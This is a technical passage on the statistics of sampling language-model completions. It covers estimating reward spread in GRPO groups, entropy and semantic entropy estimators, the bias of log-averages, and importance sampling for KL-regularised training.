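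Bay and Yearick describe σ̂ as the exact length of the update, which is true only if the difference between the average scores of passes and fails has length 1, as it does in their one-parameter example. In a real model, the length of that difference varies. With one pass in eight completions, the average score of the passes is a single completion's score, so it is very noisy. If scores had nothing to do with rewards, this extra noise would exactly offset the smaller σ̂, and the update would have the same root-mean-square length for one pass as for four. So σ̂ measures how much weight the update gives to the contrast between passes and fails, not how far the parameters move.

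The identity applies to the first update after sampling, with pass/fail rewards. It leaves out GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model and its clipping, which limits how far one batch can change the model.

That penalty can still change the model when every completion in a group gets the same reward. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on problems that the model never solved. The reward and the part of the loss that depends on it stayed at zero throughout, but the shortest responses became much shorter, which they attribute to the penalty. On easy problems, the reward-dependent loss fell to zero once accuracy reached 100%.

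### How common unanimous groups are

Big-Math is a collection of mathematics problems. It includes success rates for 215,608 of them, each measured from 64 completions by Llama-3.1-8B. Bay and Yearick applied the formula for unanimous groups to each measured rate and averaged over the problems. At n = 8, they found that an average of 44% of groups would be unanimous. They also drew smaller groups directly from the 64 recorded results.

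| n | Unanimous groups, from the formula | Unanimous groups, counted directly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 59% |
| 8 | 44% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 30% |
| 32 | 23% | not reported |
| 64 | 17% | 11% |

The 11% in the last row combines the 4.0% of problems that the model failed in all 64 completions with the 7.2% that it solved in all 64.

The direct counts are more reliable than the formula, although Bay and Yearick attribute the small gaps between the two at n = 8 and 16 to the limited pool of 64 completions. A random subset of eight from 64 independent completions is itself a sample of eight independent completions. The formula treats each measured success rate as the true one, but sampling noise pushes some measured rates too close to 0 or 1, which makes the formula overstate the chance of a unanimous group. The difference is negligible at n = 8, but at n = 64 the formula's answer is about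 50% higher than the direct count.

They also conclude that the 11% would stay unanimous at every group size. The data don't show this, because a problem with a success rate of 0.01 has a 53% chance of no passes in 64 attempts. Some of the 11% probably have a small spread that a larger group would reveal.

The share of unanimous groups depends on the model as well as the problems. A stronger model would have more Big-Math problems that it always solves and fewer that it always fails, so the share could rise or fall. The share also changes during training. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable parameter, the unanimous share at n = 8 rose towards one as the prompts became easy, and it followed the formula almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). This is weak evidence about language models, because the simulation drew independent pass/fail results from known success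 rates and the formula is exact for such draws. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until it has enough mixed groups.

### When the true spread is small

All the completions in a group can get the same reward by bad luck, even when the prompt has a useful spread of rewards, and a larger group then helps. If the true spread is close to zero, more completions help very little. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the standard deviation of its rewards does. The expected gradient is the direction an update would move the parameters if it averaged over all possible completions.

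The gradient is the average, over the model's completions, of the score multiplied by the reward minus its mean. If nearly all completions get the same reward, nearly all of these differences are close to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of the score.

The theorem of Razin and colleagues expresses the limit in terms of the network. For rewards between −1 and 1 and completions of L tokens:

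length of expected gradient ≤ 6Lγ · (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3)

Here γ is the largest sensitivity of the network's raw token outputs to its parameters. Cutting the standard deviation by a factor of 1,000 cuts the limit by a factor of 100. The mean reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a prompt whose completions are all equally bad gives zero gradient, just like one whose completions are all perfect. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a large spread doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

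To see how often this happens, they estimated the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's reward from ten completions, using seven text-generation datasets and two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three datasets, many prompts had a standard deviation near zero and a low average reward. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards of these prompts less than those of other prompts. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 with reinforcement learning and 0.05 with supervised training on correct answers.

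Ten completions give only a rough estimate of the spread. If rewards were normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation would be 23% of the true value, which is good enough to tell a tiny spread from a large one. But if each completion has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0, the true standard deviation is 0.10, yet 90% of the time all ten completions will get 0 and the estimated spread will be zero. Some prompts in the plots may have had a larger spread than estimated.

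In a separate experiment, Razin and colleagues ruled out sampling error by training small networks on classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly instead of sampling. For some inputs, they first trained the network to favour only wrong labels, so that almost every output had the same low reward. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

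Raising the learning rate or the temperature didn't solve the problem on NarrativeQA either. Supervised training before reinforcement learning did, and it raised the final average training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. The supervised training introduced better completions, which gave the rewards some spread. The models were small by current standards, and Razin and colleagues left larger models and rewards learned from human feedback to later work.

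### Bounds that assume almost nothing

The standard errors above depend on the shape of the reward distribution, which an evaluator often doesn't know. Scholten and colleagues give bounds on the mean and standard deviation that require only independent completions and rewards between 0 and 1.

They start from the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that a reward is at most x. The sample version, Fₙ(x), is the fraction of sampled rewards that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the two curves. With probability at least 1 − α, the true curve stays within ε of the sample curve at every x, where:

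ε = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

At 95% confidence, ε is 0.136 for 100 completions and 0.014 for 10,000. Scholten and colleagues' appendix also gives a formula for the n needed to reach a chosen ε, but the formula is valid only for a one-sided bound. For ε = 0.05 at 95% confidence, it gives about 600 completions, while a two-sided band needs 738.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the mean is one minus the area under F, so shifting the whole curve up or down by ε changes the mean by ε. The bounds on the mean are therefore the sample average plus or minus ε, widened slightly because the range is divided into finite steps. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same width with less work, so the band helps only an evaluator who wants more than the mean. A single band covers the mean, the standard deviation and the probability of exceeding any threshold at the same time.

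To bound the standard deviation, they divide the range of rewards into intervals. For each interval, they take the largest possible squared distance from the mean, allowing for uncertainty in the mean. They then put as much probability on the distant intervals as the band allows. This gives only an upper bound, which suits their purpose of checking how much supposedly deleted information a model might still reveal.

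This bound is very loose for consistent models. Suppose every sampled completion gets a reward of exactly 0.5, so the sample standard deviation is zero. The band still allows a probability of ε at reward 0 and another ε at reward 1. That distribution has a standard deviation of √(ε/2), so the upper bound must be at least that large.

| n | Band around the distribution, 95% confidence | Lowest possible upper bound on the standard deviation when every reward is 0.5 |
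|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | 0.08 |

The last column falls with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes sixteen times as many completions. Even with 10,000 identical rewards, the bound is no lower than 0.08.

Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 completions per question and used 99% confidence, which makes the two-sided band ±0.051. For one question, they compared the estimates with the bounds at different sample sizes and found that the estimates of both the mean and the standard deviation settled quickly. But estimates can settle before the sample includes a rare completion. If one completion in 10,000 reveals a secret, a sample of 1,024 will contain no such completion 90% of the time, and both estimates will look stable without it. The bounds allow for such completions, so they are much wider than necessary when there are none.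 For unbounded rewards like those of prompt A, no bound of this kind exists, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could have any reward.

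## How well do n completions show the mean and spread of log-probability?

The model gives the exact log-probability of every sampled completion, so no judge is needed. The expected negative log-probability is the entropy of the distribution over completions, so its average over n sampled completions is an unbiased estimate of that entropy. This works even if the sample misses nearly all possible completions and contains no repeats.

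The standard errors follow the same formulas as for rewards. For prompt A, whose log-probabilities have a mean of −150 and a standard deviation of 20 nats, they are:

| n | Standard error of the mean (nats) | Standard error of the estimated standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The last column assumes that the log-probabilities are roughly normal and that the sum of squares is divided by n − 1.

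A small relative error in entropy can mean a large error in the effective number of completions, which is the exponential of entropy. This is the number of equally likely completions that would be just as unpredictable. An error of 2 nats in 150 changes it by a factor of 7, and an error of 5 nats by a factor of about 150.

These standard errors require the log-probability to have a finite variance. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) proves that it does for all Transformer-based language models. The paper also uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that the chance of an error of ε or more in the sample mean is at most the variance divided by nε². For prompt A with 100 completions, the chance of an error of 5 nats or more is at most 16% by this inequality and about 1% by the normal approximation.

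### How the mean and spread grow with length

A completion's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its mean grows roughly in proportion to length. Suppose the tokens' contributions are independent and have the same mean and standard deviation. If all completions have the same length, the variances add up, so the standard deviation of the log-probability grows with the square root of the length. If lengths vary, longer completions also accumulate more nats, which adds spread that grows in direct proportion to the average length.

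| Average length in tokens | Entropy of the tokens (nats) | Standard deviation, fixed length | Standard deviation, length varying by 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 15 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 47 | 143 |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 150 | 1,360 |

The first row with varying length resembles prompt A. When length is fixed, the spread falls from 10% of the mean to 1% as completions get longer, but it never falls below 9% when length varies.

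A classical theorem, the asymptotic equipartition property, covers the fixed-length case. If every token is drawn independently from the same distribution, the log-probability per token approaches minus the entropy of that distribution as the text gets longer. Language models don't satisfy this assumption, because each next-token distribution depends on all the text so far.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version of the law that applies to text sampled from a language model. At each position, the negative log-probability of the sampled token equals the entropy of the next-token distribution plus a deviation with mean zero. Over a long text these deviations average out, even though the tokens depend on one another. The negative log-probability per token therefore approaches the average next-token entropy along that particular text.

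Under the theorem, two completions of one prompt can still approach different values. Suppose a model answers half the time in a terse style with 1 nat per token and half the time in a florid style with 2. A single completion of 10,000 tokens will give a precise estimate of 1 or 2, but the true average is 1.5. Estimating that average requires more completions, however long each one is.

Mudireddy and colleagues checked the theorem on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the texts they plotted, the per-token score of a model's own output stayed within two predicted standard deviations of that text's average entropy. For a magazine article and a text by ChatGPT, Llama's score was several standard deviations above the text's average entropy. The result for the models' own output mainly confirms that the calculations were right, since the theorem holds for any text a model samples from its own distribution.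 The experiment compares each text's score with the same text's entropy, so it doesn't show whether different completions of one prompt have similar per-token scores.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* reports that entropy per token declined along the completions of base models, which have had no instruction training, and stayed steadier in instruction-tuned ones. Entropy per token also varied with completion length. For Qwen3-8B on coding prompts, the average correlation between the two was −0.41 for the base model and 0.61 for the tuned one. A positive correlation widens the spread of total log-probability, because longer completions also tend to have higher entropy per token.

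### Two different per-token averages

People often divide log-probability by length to make completions comparable. They either average the per-token scores of the completions or divide the total log-probability by the total number of tokens. Suppose one completion has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −20 nats, and another has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −50 nats. The first method averages −2 and −0.5 to get −1.25 nats per token, and the second divides −70 by 110 to get −0.64. The second result is closer to the long completion's score because that method weights completions by length, while the first weights them equally.

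The two methods converge to different true values, so a larger sample doesn't eliminate the difference between them. The average of per-token scores is an unbiased estimate of its true value. The ratio of totals has a small bias because its denominator also varies from sample to sample, but this bias shrinks as 1/n.

Whether the average counts every completion equally or every token equally can change a conclusion. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* reports both averages as an effective number of choices per token, the exponential of the entropy per token. On mathematics problems, instruction tuning reduced this number for Llama-3.1-8B by 72% (from 5.31 to 1.51) when every completion counted equally, and by 51% (from 3.57 to 1.76) when every token did.

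### When the scores don't match the samples

The average is unbiased only if the completions are sampled from the same distribution used to compute their log-probabilities. A common mistake is to sample at one temperature and score at another. Suppose the three answers from the earlier example (Jupiter, jupiter and Saturn) are single tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their entropy is 1.03 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the entropy falls to 0.85. If an evaluator samples at 0.5 but uses the original log-probabilities, the average negative log-probability converges to 0.91, which is not the entropy of either distribution.

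Truncated sampling causes a similar error. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the kept tokens hold 95% of the probability at each position and the evaluator computes log-probabilities without this rescaling, each token's score is off by 0.05 nats. The error over 100 tokens is 5 nats, as large as prompt A's standard error with 16 completions. Unlike the standard error, it doesn't shrink as n grows.

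Rescaling makes the estimate correct for the truncated distribution, but not for the full model. A text from another source may also contain a token that the truncation excludes, which gives the text a probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity. Mudireddy and colleagues, who used the top 100 tokens, avoided this by replacing the least probable token on the list with the missing one.

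A length limit cuts off the longest completions, so the nats from their missing tokens aren't counted. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, the limit was 4,000 tokens. Most combinations of model and task had fewer than 1% of completions cut off, but the base version of Gemma-3-12B had 4.3% cut off on coding prompts, where its estimated entropy was 492 nats with a standard error of 25. If those completions would have continued for another 1,000 tokens on average, at the model's usual rate of nearly 1 nat per token, the estimate is about 41 nats too low. If they had become repetitive, the bias is much smaller. The percentage of cut completions isn't enough to tell which case applies, and discarding those completions would increase the bias.

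Software can also introduce a mismatch. Many teams sample with a fast inference program and recompute the log-probabilities with separate training software. Differences in rounding and in the order of operations give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Over 100 tokens, discrepancies of 0.01 nats per token add up to about 0.1 nats if they are random, but to 1 nat if they are all in the same direction. Scoring the same completions with both programs shows whether the discrepancies are random or consistent.

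### Entropy of meanings

The entropy of completions includes differences in wording, so a model that always gives the same answer in a hundred different phrasings has high entropy. Semantic entropy ignores the wording. The usual procedure, described by McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, is to sample n completions, group those that imply one another, and compute the entropy of the groups. People use the result to flag answers that are likely to be wrong.

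Since nobody can list every phrasing of a meaning, the simplest version of the method uses each meaning's share of the sample as its probability. Entropy calculated from these shares is a plug-in estimate, which is too low on average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) attributes this bias to Jensen's inequality, since −x ln x is concave.

The size of the bias follows from the same approximation as for the standard deviation of pass/fail rewards. The curve has curvature −1/p at p, and the variance of a share is p(1 − p)/n. Half their product is −(1 − p)/(2n), and adding this up over K meanings gives:

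bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2n)

With five meanings and ten completions, the entropy estimate is about 0.2 nats too low. If the five meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is 1.61 nats and the exact shortfall is 0.23 nats.

The approximation fails when there are more meanings than completions. Ten completions can't give a plug-in entropy above ln 10 = 2.3 nats, whatever the true value is. Prompt A's completions are all worded differently, so if we counted exact wordings instead of meanings, the plug-in estimate from 100 completions would be ln 100 = 4.6 nats. The average negative log-probability of the same completions would be within a few nats of the true entropy of 150 nats.

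### Corrections for unseen meanings

Statisticians have proposed many corrections. The table applies five formulas to one sample of ten completions, in which one meaning appears five times, another twice, and three others once each.

| Estimate | Method | Result (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Uses the sample shares | 1.36 |
| Miller–Madow | Adds (K − 1)/(2n) | 1.56 |
| Digamma | For a meaning seen k times, replaces ln(n/k) by 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1) | 1.59 |
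| Jackknife | Takes n times the plug-in estimate, minus n − 1 times the average plug-in estimate with one completion left out | 1.72 |
| Chao–Shen | Shrinks the shares to make room for unseen meanings, then divides each term by the chance that the sample would include that meaning | 1.81 |

Since K is usually unknown, the Miller–Madow row uses the number of meanings observed, a common substitute that *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes. That count leaves out meanings the sample missed. Chao–Shen estimates the total probability of these missed meanings as the fraction of completions whose meaning appears only once, here 3 in 10. If all ten completions have different meanings, this fraction is 1 and the formula is undefined.

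*A note on entropy estimation* (Schürmann, 2015) proves that the digamma estimate is less biased than the plug-in estimate and that its bias is at most K/n. A second version adds an alternating series and has a bias of at most (K + 1)/(2n). When the model always gives the same answer, the true entropy is zero, but this second version is off by about 1/(2n).

No single correction is always best. Arora and colleagues compared several on word frequencies in five languages, and the best one depended on the sample size. They also repeated a published study of the association between nouns and adjectives in gendered languages, and replacing the plug-in estimate with a Bayesian one nearly halved the measured association.

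### Tests with ten completions

Methods based on semantic entropy typically use about ten completions per question. McCabe and colleagues tested how accurate that is, using five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They compared the estimates with a semantic entropy computed from 100 completions and their probabilities. The plug-in estimate was too low on average. Their correction works like Chao–Shen, but it estimates the number of unseen meanings partly from the similarity between pairs of answers, so it still works when every meaning appears only once.

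This correction had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the error was 2.04 with the plug-in estimate, 1.31 with Chao–Shen and 0.73 with the new correction. For Gemma-3 on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the error fell only from 0.09 to 0.06. The reference value comes from 100 completions, which can miss rare meanings, so it may be too low and the true errors could be larger.

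Counting the different meanings, with a correction for unseen ones, was enough to flag wrong answers. Two such estimates ranked above all but one of the other methods that don't need the model's probabilities. An evaluator who only wants to rank questions by uncertainty may not need an accurate entropy estimate.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes another way to estimate the probability of unseen meanings. The method starts with a guess for this probability, shrinks the observed shares to make room for it, and spreads it over an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then calculates how much probability a sample of size n would miss on average, and adjusts the guess until it matches that amount.

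In simulations with ten samples from each of 72 known distributions, SENECA had the lowest average error for every family of distributions when there were more categories than samples. In those cases, the methods with the least bias, such as Chao–Shen, tended to have the most variance, while the plug-in estimate had low variance but high bias. SENECA's advantage was smaller in a practical test, detecting wrong answers from language models, where a variant of it came third overall and second among entropy-based methods.

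Corrections can also fail without warning. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied them to a related measure in small neural networks. As the number of categories approached the number of samples, the Miller–Madow correction produced impossible negative values. The digamma and coverage-based corrections barely changed the uncorrected value, which looked plausible but was wrong. If nearly every completion in a sample has its own meaning, it is safe to conclude that the entropy is high, but the exact figure is unreliable.

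### Reward and log-probability together

An evaluator who has both numbers for each completion can ask whether the more probable completions are also the better ones. Tan and colleagues studied this for models trained on human preferences, but they used the log-probability under the original model, before that training. In the ideal case, the training gives completion y the probability q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Here p is the original model, β sets how strongly training penalises drifting from it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over n completions from the trained model gives:

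average ln p + (average reward)/β = average ln q + ln Z

The average of ln q converges to minus the entropy of the trained model's completions, so the left-hand side approaches a constant. Tan and colleagues conclude that a large sample with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability under the original model. They call this the probability–quality trade-off.

For a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, though, average reward and average log-probability each approach their true values as n grows, with no trade-off between them. The remaining fluctuations need not show a trade-off either. Over repeated samples of n completions, the correlation between the two averages is the same as the correlation between reward and log-probability in single completions, whatever n is. The averages can show a different relationship only across samples from different distributions.

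Their experiment did this by varying the sampling settings. They took a model based on Llama 2 7B and sampled two completions for each of 1,000 prompts, under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Across individual completions, reward and log-probability had a rank correlation of +0.38. They then resampled each setting's completions into 2,000 large collections. Across these collections, average reward and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.93. Higher temperatures gave lower log-probabilities and higher rewards. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes direction when the data are grouped.

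The −0.93 comes from 50,000 pairs of averages, but these are effectively only 25 data points, which makes it weaker evidence than 50,000 independent pairs would be. Each collection consisted of 200,000 draws from the same 2,000 completions, so collections from one setting had almost identical averages. The equation above applies to one distribution at a time, so it doesn't by itself guarantee a straight line across 25 distributions.

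Neither correlation describes a typical prompt, because both mix completions of different prompts. Suppose completions of an easy prompt average −50 nats in log-probability and 0.8 in reward, while completions of a hard prompt average −250 nats and 0.2. Within each prompt, log-probability has a standard deviation of 20 nats, reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is −0.3. Pooling equal numbers of completions from both prompts gives a correlation of +0.78, because the easy prompt has shorter answers, which have higher log-probabilities, and also higher rewards.

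Estimating the correlation within a single prompt takes many completions. For roughly normal data with true correlation ρ, the standard error is about (1 − ρ²)/√(n − 1). If the true correlation is zero, the standard error is 0.26 with 16 completions, so an estimate of 0.4 or −0.4 would not be unusual. It falls to 0.10 with 100 completions and 0.05 with 400. On prompt B, there is a 44% chance that all 16 completions fail, which leaves the correlation undefined.

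A more precise option is to compute the correlation within each prompt and average the results. With 16 completions for each of 100 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.026 if the true correlation is zero for every prompt. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* used this approach for the correlation between length and entropy per token, with 100 completions for each of 100 prompts per task. For each completion, it summed the entropies of the next-token distributions. This sum has the same expected value as the negative log-probability.

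The analysis converted each correlation r to Fisher's z, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), averaged the z values, and converted the result back to a correlation. The variance of z is about 1/(n − 3) whatever the true correlation is. Averaging this way gives strong correlations more influence than a plain average does. For example, 0 and 0.9 average to 0.63 instead of 0.45. With 100 completions per prompt, the bias of a single correlation is at most about 0.002, so this extra influence matters more than the bias the conversion is meant to avoid.

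The standard errors came from a bootstrap over whole prompts. Each of 2,000 rounds drew 100 prompts with replacement, kept all 100 completions of every prompt drawn, and recomputed the result. The standard error was the standard deviation of the 2,000 results. Resampling the 10,000 completions individually would have made the standard errors too small, because completions of the same prompt resemble one another.

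The correlations, averaged over prompts, had standard errors of 0.011 to 0.041. If all prompts had the same true correlation, sampling noise alone would give standard errors of about 0.01 or less, so the larger values suggest that the correlation differs between prompts. For a single prompt, a correlation near zero estimated from 100 completions has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2.

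## What happens when the quantity is the logarithm of an average?

The mean log-probability is an average of logarithms, so a sample average estimates it without bias. Some other quantities are the logarithm of an average, and their sample estimates are too low on average. This again follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm is concave.

Suppose a model writes a chain of thought, meaning its reasoning in text, before answering a question. After half of its chains of thought it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and after the other half 0.001. The overall probability of the correct answer is 0.4505, and the logarithm of that is −0.80. An evaluator samples n chains of thought, averages the n probabilities and takes the logarithm:

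| n | Average estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −3.51 |
| 2 | −2.15 |
| 4 | −1.21 |
| 32 | −0.81 |
| True value | −0.80 |

If the evaluator averaged the logarithms instead, the expected result would be −3.51 for every n. This result is an unbiased estimate of a different quantity, the average log-probability of the answer after a single chain of thought.

### The size of the bias

Write w for the positive quantity being averaged, μ for its true mean and v for its variance. The sample average is μ(1 + δ), where δ has mean zero and variance v/(nμ²). For small δ, ln(1 + δ) is about δ − δ²/2. The first term averages to zero, so:

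bias ≈ −v / (2nμ²)

The variance of the estimated logarithm is about v/(nμ²), so the bias is about minus half the squared standard error. A standard error of 0.2 nats comes with a bias of about −0.02, which hardly matters for one prompt. Averaging over 100 prompts cuts the standard error to 0.02 but leaves the bias unchanged.

The approximation works only while δ is usually small. Suppose w is lognormal, so that ln w has a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Then v/μ² = exp(s²) − 1, which grows very quickly with s.

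| s | n | Bias from the formula | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.86 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 8 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 100 | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| 2 | 1 | −26.8 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | −3.3 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 100 | −0.27 | −0.12 |

The actual bias with one completion is exactly −s²/2, and its magnitude can only shrink as n grows. For s = 2 and n = 8, the formula gives a bias larger in magnitude than the actual bias with one completion, so it is useless there.

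### Reference answers after a chain of thought

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on trained models in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models with several rewards, including the probability of a reference answer and its logarithm. They estimated the log-probability of the reference answers using either one or 32 chains of thought per question. The table shows some of their results, in nats per answer token.

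| Model and questions | Reward used in training | n = 1 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Log-probability | −0.79 | −0.68 |
| Llama, MATH | Average token probability | −1.08 | −0.77 |
| Llama, MATH | Probability | −1.97 | −1.32 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Log-probability | −0.59 | −0.56 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Pass/fail | −3.55 | −2.38 |
| Llama, written proofs | Probability | −1.286 | −1.285 |

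The gap is small for models trained with log-probability as the reward. This reward heavily penalises any chain of thought that makes the reference answer nearly impossible, so the answer's probability probably varies less between chains. With pass/fail rewards, a model's expected reward barely falls when an unlikely answer becomes a thousand times less likely.

The choice of n can change which model appears better. Llama fine-tuned to answer MATH questions without a chain of thought scored −0.97, which is exact because there are no chains of thought to average over. The model trained on average token probability appears worse when its score is estimated from one chain of thought (−1.08) but better when it is estimated from 32 (−0.77). The same reversal happens for both models on DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems.

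The gap is almost zero on the proofs, partly because the scores are per token. A gap of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.3 nats over a 300-token proof. The models trained on log-probability had also shortened their chains of thought on long answers to between 5 and 17 tokens, so little in them could vary.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues computed the 32-sample estimate less often during training, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same points in training. They also note that the estimate is always too low on average, even at n = 32. The size of the bias at n = 32 is unknown.

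The larger sample made little difference in training. JEPO, an earlier method, uses the logarithm of the average over four chains of thought as its reward. Researchers who compared it with the plain log-probability reward found no strong difference when the model always chose its most probable answer, and concluded that the extra complexity wasn't worthwhile.

### The normalising constant in KL-regularised training

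As described earlier, ideal training with a drift penalty of strength β gives completion y the probability p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where p is the original model. The best achievable value of average reward minus β times the KL divergence is:

V = β ln Z = β ln E[exp(r/β)]

E is the average over the original model's completions. Subtracting V from a completion's reward gives β times the change in its log-probability under ideal training. V approaches the mean reward when β is very large and the highest possible reward when β is close to zero.

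For prompt A, whose rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exp(r/β) is lognormal with s = 1/β, and V = 1/(2β). Multiplying the normal density by exp(r/β) shifts its mean to 1/β without changing its width, so the average of exp(r/β) comes mostly from rewards near 1/β. At β = 0.2, those rewards are near 5, and only one completion in 3.5 million has a reward of 5 or more.

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample with the ratio of the two densities. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the required number of samples is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the target and the sampling distribution, provided the logarithm of the ratio doesn't vary too much. Their theory also covers estimates of normalising constants like Z. For prompt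 A, the target is the shifted normal distribution and the KL divergence is 1/(2β²), so the estimate needs roughly exp(1/(2β²)) samples.

| β | Threshold | True V | Average estimate, n = 8 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 90 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| 0.2 | 268,000 | 2.50 | 1.06 | 1.69 | 2.20 |

The threshold marks roughly where the sample starts to include the completions that matter. An accurate estimate takes considerably more completions. With eight completions at β = 0.5, the estimate is still 30% too low on average.

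The theorem also gives the threshold only as a range, whose width depends on the typical variation in the logarithm of the density ratio. For prompt A this variation is 1/β nats. At β = 0.2 it is 5 nats, a factor of about 150 in either direction, so the range runs from 1,800 to 40 million completions. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) proposes a single necessary and sufficient condition to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds for rare events.

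Choosing n by the variance would give a much larger number. At β = 0.2, reducing the standard error to the size of Z takes 72 billion completions, because the variance depends on extremely rare and large weights that have little effect on a typical estimate. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) shows that the KL divergence can be an arbitrarily better guide to the required sample size than the variance.

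Yang, Salamatian and colleagues found the same scale in a different problem in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024). For a simplified model with independent tokens and a reward that adds up over tokens, they proved that picking the best of exp(KL) completions gives nearly the same average reward as ideal training with that KL divergence. A much smaller sample usually contains no completion as good as a typical one from the ideally trained model.

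### Why a bad estimate can look precise

As with the speed-up prompt, a sample that misses the large weights also has too little spread, so its estimated standard error is small and the estimate appears to have converged. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a convergence check of this kind will usually pass by some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, regardless of how many samples the problem needs. That size is far too large to be practical in the theorem (about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1), but they show the same failure in a small example with binomial distributions.

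One proposed check is to compute the largest weight as a share of the total, average that share over repeated samples, and accept n only if the average is below a limit such as 1%. At β = 0.2, a reward of 2.5 has more than seven times the weight of a reward of 2.1, so the best completion often accounts for most of the total, and the check correctly rejects such samples. It still fails if a very rare completion has a huge weight and all the others have similar weights, because a sample that misses the rare completion looks balanced.

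### Training methods that estimate V from a few completions

Training often uses pass/fail rewards, which make the problem much easier. If p is the success probability, then Z = 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1), and no density ratio can exceed 1/p. For prompt B, where p = 0.05, the threshold is therefore at most 20 completions, however small β is.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called A\*-PO that uses this estimate. The method samples n completions of every prompt from the original model and estimates V once. It then trains on one new completion per prompt at a time, moving the change in that completion's log-probability towards its reward minus V. The main experiments used n = 8 and β = 0.5 for the estimate.

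With those settings, prompt B has a true V of 0.139. The estimate averages 0.110 and has a standard error of 0.16, so noise is a bigger problem than bias. At β = 1/8, the true V is 0.63 but the estimate averages only 0.25, because two-thirds of samples contain no passing completion and give an estimate of zero.

Brantley and colleagues varied n from 1 to 32 when training a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. As n grew, the training loss fell steadily and the training reward rose almost steadily, but accuracy on the test problems began to level off at n = 8. Results also improved as they lowered β from infinity to 1/8, though the researchers warn that going lower may make V higher than the model can reach.

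The levelling-off at eight doesn't show that eight completions estimate V accurately. The method uses β = 0.5 to estimate V but β = 0.001 in the training loss. For prompt B, V is 0.14 at β = 0.5 and 0.997 at β = 0.001. In practice, the estimate works as a smoothed baseline between the average reward and the best reward, and it doesn't need to match the V of the training objective.

The theorem assumes a single β throughout. Its bound on the performance lost through errors in V shrinks only as n^(−1/4). The bound also contains the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/p, where p is a lower limit on the success probability of every prompt. A small β therefore doesn't necessarily make the bound very large, but it can if the original model almost never solves some prompt.

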